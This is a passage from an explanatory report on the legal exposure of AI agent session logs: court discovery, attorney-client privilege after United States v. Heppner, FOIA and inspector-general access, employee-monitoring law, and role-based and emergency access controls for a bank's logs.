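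Wen and Li's experiment suggests that de-identification protects users only partly. But a random sample has an advantage over a search by OpenAI, because the company under suspicion doesn't choose the evidence.

The dispute then turned to missing logs. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", in the words of a lawyer quoted in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized routine practices in a heavily contested lawsuit, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

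A court can also restrict what a party does with confidential evidence it receives. In Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark case, a protective order required written assurances about security and deletion before anyone submitted Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. Tillman gave a desktop agent access to a folder of these files without providing the assurances, and argued that this wasn't an upload because the files stayed on the local drive. On 2 December 2026 a magistrate judge in Kansas held that giving the agent access counted as submission (Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). If Keller's lawyers received the bank's log under a similar order, they would have to provide such assurances before giving their own agent access to it.

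### United States v. Heppner

Courts cannot order the disclosure of every document. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers, and sometimes others, prepare for litigation. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled on whether either protection covers a defendant's exchanges with a public AI platform.

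Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on possible defenses and later gave them to a lawyer. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents containing his exchanges with Claude.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege didn't apply:

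- Claude isn't a lawyer.
- The exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on users' text and disclose it to others, including regulators.
- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, and no lawyer had directed Heppner to use it.

The documents weren't work product either, because Heppner wrote them without a lawyer's direction and they didn't reflect the lawyer's strategy. None of this required anyone at Anthropic to have read them, contrary to what Diamond and Sheridan infer from the case.

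Other courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff's opinion came out, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled in Warner v. Gilbarco that a person without a lawyer hadn't lost work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes the description of AI platforms as "tools, not persons". In March, a Colorado court held that an AI provider's storage of material doesn't automatically end its protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*. These rulings concern only work-product protection, which is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege because showing the material to an outsider who isn't an opponent usually doesn't waive the protection.

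The disagreement doesn't matter for most agent logs in a bank. The fraud analyst wasn't seeking legal advice, so the Keller session wouldn't be privileged under any of these rulings. The disagreement does matter when the bank's lawyers use an agent, for instance to assess a complaint from Keller. The bank would have a much better case for privilege than Heppner did if its contract barred the vendor from training on or disclosing the text, and a better one still if it ran the model itself. Rakoff also left open whether an AI tool that a lawyer directs someone to use could count as the lawyer's agent. The Heppner ruling doesn't decide the case that National Law Review calls the most important, in which a party with a lawyer uses a company's own AI service.

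Judge Rakoff noted that Heppner waived any privilege in information from his lawyer by typing it into Claude. An employee who lets a consumer AI tool search a shared folder could likewise waive privilege in a legal memo without knowing the memo was there. Banks should therefore keep agents for legal work separate from their other agents.

### The public, inspectors general and Congress

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason, but it doesn't apply to private banks. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that FOIA covers material that an agency created or obtained and controls when the request arrives. This test differs from the one in the National Archives memo, so an unused log on an agency's AI platform might be open to a request even though the agency had no duty to keep it. The agency can delete such a log on its usual schedule,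 but not to avoid a request it has already received.

Requests for prompts have succeeded in Britain as well as in Washington State. In March 2025, New Scientist published the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, which it had obtained under the UK's freedom-of-information law. They included a question about which podcasts he should appear on.

Several FOIA exemptions would protect parts of an agent log:

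| Exemption | What an agency can withhold | Example in an agent log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Information that certain other laws keep secret | Tax data; suspicious activity reports |
| 5 | Some internal drafts and deliberations | The benefits agent's draft denial |
| 6 | Personal, medical and similar files, if release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | The claimant's medical letters |
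| 8 | Reports on the examination of banks | Passages from an examination report |

The agency must still release any part it can reasonably separate. If the log has fixed fields, the agency can hide the claimant's name and release the times and tool names, but an employee has to read every page of free text. An agency that expects many requests therefore has a practical reason to log facts instead of content.

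If the agency retrieves session logs by claimants' names, the Privacy Act generally gives the claimant a right to see their own without relying on FOIA. The log would show which medical letters the agent opened.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, have much stronger rights to see logs than the public does. The Inspector General Act gives them access to records, documents and "other materials" available to their agency, so they can demand a log even if it isn't a federal record. Since 2016, an agency can refuse only if Congress has expressly limited the inspector general's access. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from an AI vendor.

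Congressional committees can subpoena logs too. The Privacy Act permits disclosure to a committee on matters within its jurisdiction, and FOIA's exemptions don't authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress. An individual member acting without a committee has far weaker rights. Agencies and committees often negotiate over redactions, and a log with separate fields gives them more options than disclosing everything or nothing.

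### The employee in the log

A manager could use the agent log to rank the whole fraud team, for example by how long each analyst took to accept a draft.

European law limits how far employers can monitor employees' messages. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), a company had read an employee's private messages on a work account and dismissed him for using the account for personal purposes. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Reading content needs a stronger justification than recording the flow of messages, so a bank that logs only metadata can justify its monitoring more easily.

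Under the GDPR, an employer usually can't rely on employees' consent, because employees can't freely refuse. The employer needs another lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest in checking the agent, and can't then freely reuse the log to judge the analyst.

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its employees' elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. The courts apply this rule even when the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. In January 2024, the Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's challenge to ChatGPT because staff used private accounts whose data the employer couldn't see. An employer can see the data in a company agent's central log, so a German bank would probably have to agree with its works council on who may read the log and for what purpose.

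US law is much looser. New York, for example, requires private employers that monitor e-mail or internet use to tell new employees in writing and post a notice, but doesn't require them to have a particular reason. The analyst in New York would know about the log but could do little to limit it.

### The argument for logging less

Because so many people can demand a log, and nobody can steal, subpoena or request one that doesn't exist, an institution might reasonably decide to keep as little as possible. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who makes a similar point about OpenAI. He says a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

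The OpenAI order is good evidence for this argument, since ZDR customers had no stored text for the order to reach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports that other organizations then sought ZDR agreements. The case also shows that short retention protects data less than no retention does, because a court can suspend a 30-day deletion schedule.

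Keeping no log doesn't fully protect an organization, because a court can order it to start one. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file sharing, to start preserving visitor data that passed briefly through its servers' memory, even though the site had switched logging off. The court let the site mask visitors' internet addresses.

One reply is that the law requires some logs. A broker-dealer can't discard the e-mail about Keller, and a federal agency can't switch off its security logs. But the argument is about logs beyond the legal minimum.

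Another reply is that a court may assume missing evidence was unfavorable, which lawyers call an adverse inference, but the rules limit when it can do so. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails and the lost information can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm. It can tell a jury to presume that the information was unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A bank is therefore fairly safe if it never logged the text of its agents' sessions for ordinary privacy reasons, but it takes a risk if it lets its usual deletion continue after Keller's lawyer writes to it.

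The most convincing reply is that the institution may itself need the log. If Keller claims that the agent sent her account history to a stranger, the bank needs the log's delivery entries to prove that it didn't. It may need a record of the prompts too. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) describes a ruling in which a federal judge held that AI prompts were part of the basis for an expert witness's opinions, because the expert's team had used them to choose which documents the expert reviewed. The team hadn't kept a complete record of the prompts.

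The argument for logging less therefore applies to extra copies of customer data, but not to records of what the agent did. The bank gains almost nothing from a fourth copy of Keller's account history, but it loses a lot if it can't show which account the agent opened and where the draft went. Whether to log the model's exact words is harder to decide, because they can either clear the bank or embarrass it, and nobody knows which when the log is written.

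### Controlling who reads the log

Access controls answer the part of the argument about leaks. The simplest is a role limit, which gives each group of readers only the fields it needs. For the Keller log, the limits might look like this:

| Reader | Ordinary access | How to see more |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on the fraud team | Full sessions of that team | Not needed |
| Security team | Times, tools and comparison facts | Emergency access |
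| Staff who maintain the log | Encrypted files, without keys | Release by two people |
| The analyst's manager | Nothing for performance reviews | A formal investigation |

Role limits can fail in an emergency. If the security team sees an agent sending files to an unknown address at 3 a.m., it can't wait until the fraud supervisor wakes up. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records, and US health privacy rules require them to have a procedure for emergency access. A bank could adapt it as follows:

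1. The security analyst selects one session and enters a reason and an incident number.
2. The system opens that session for an hour and immediately alerts someone outside the security team.
3. That person checks the next day whether the reason was genuine.

The check in the last step is essential. Without it, employees soon learn that any reason will open any session.

The bank also needs a second log that records who read the first, which session they read, when and why. Readers must not be able to edit it. It doesn't need to include content from the sessions, but it still needs protection, for the same reason as a log of who opens suspicious activity reports. The second log should also record access to itself, so that the bank doesn't need a third.

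These controls do little against a subpoena, because the bank can open its own log and a court can order it to. But separate fields and selective disclosure let the bank hand over one fact instead of a whole session.

In Europe, customers can demand part of the second log themselves. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request from a customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who wanted to know which colleagues had looked at the customer's data. The court held that the GDPR gives customers a right to learn when and why someone consulted their data. Customers can learn the names of employees who acted on the bank's instructions only if they need the names to exercise their rights, and the court must weigh that need against the employees' privacy.
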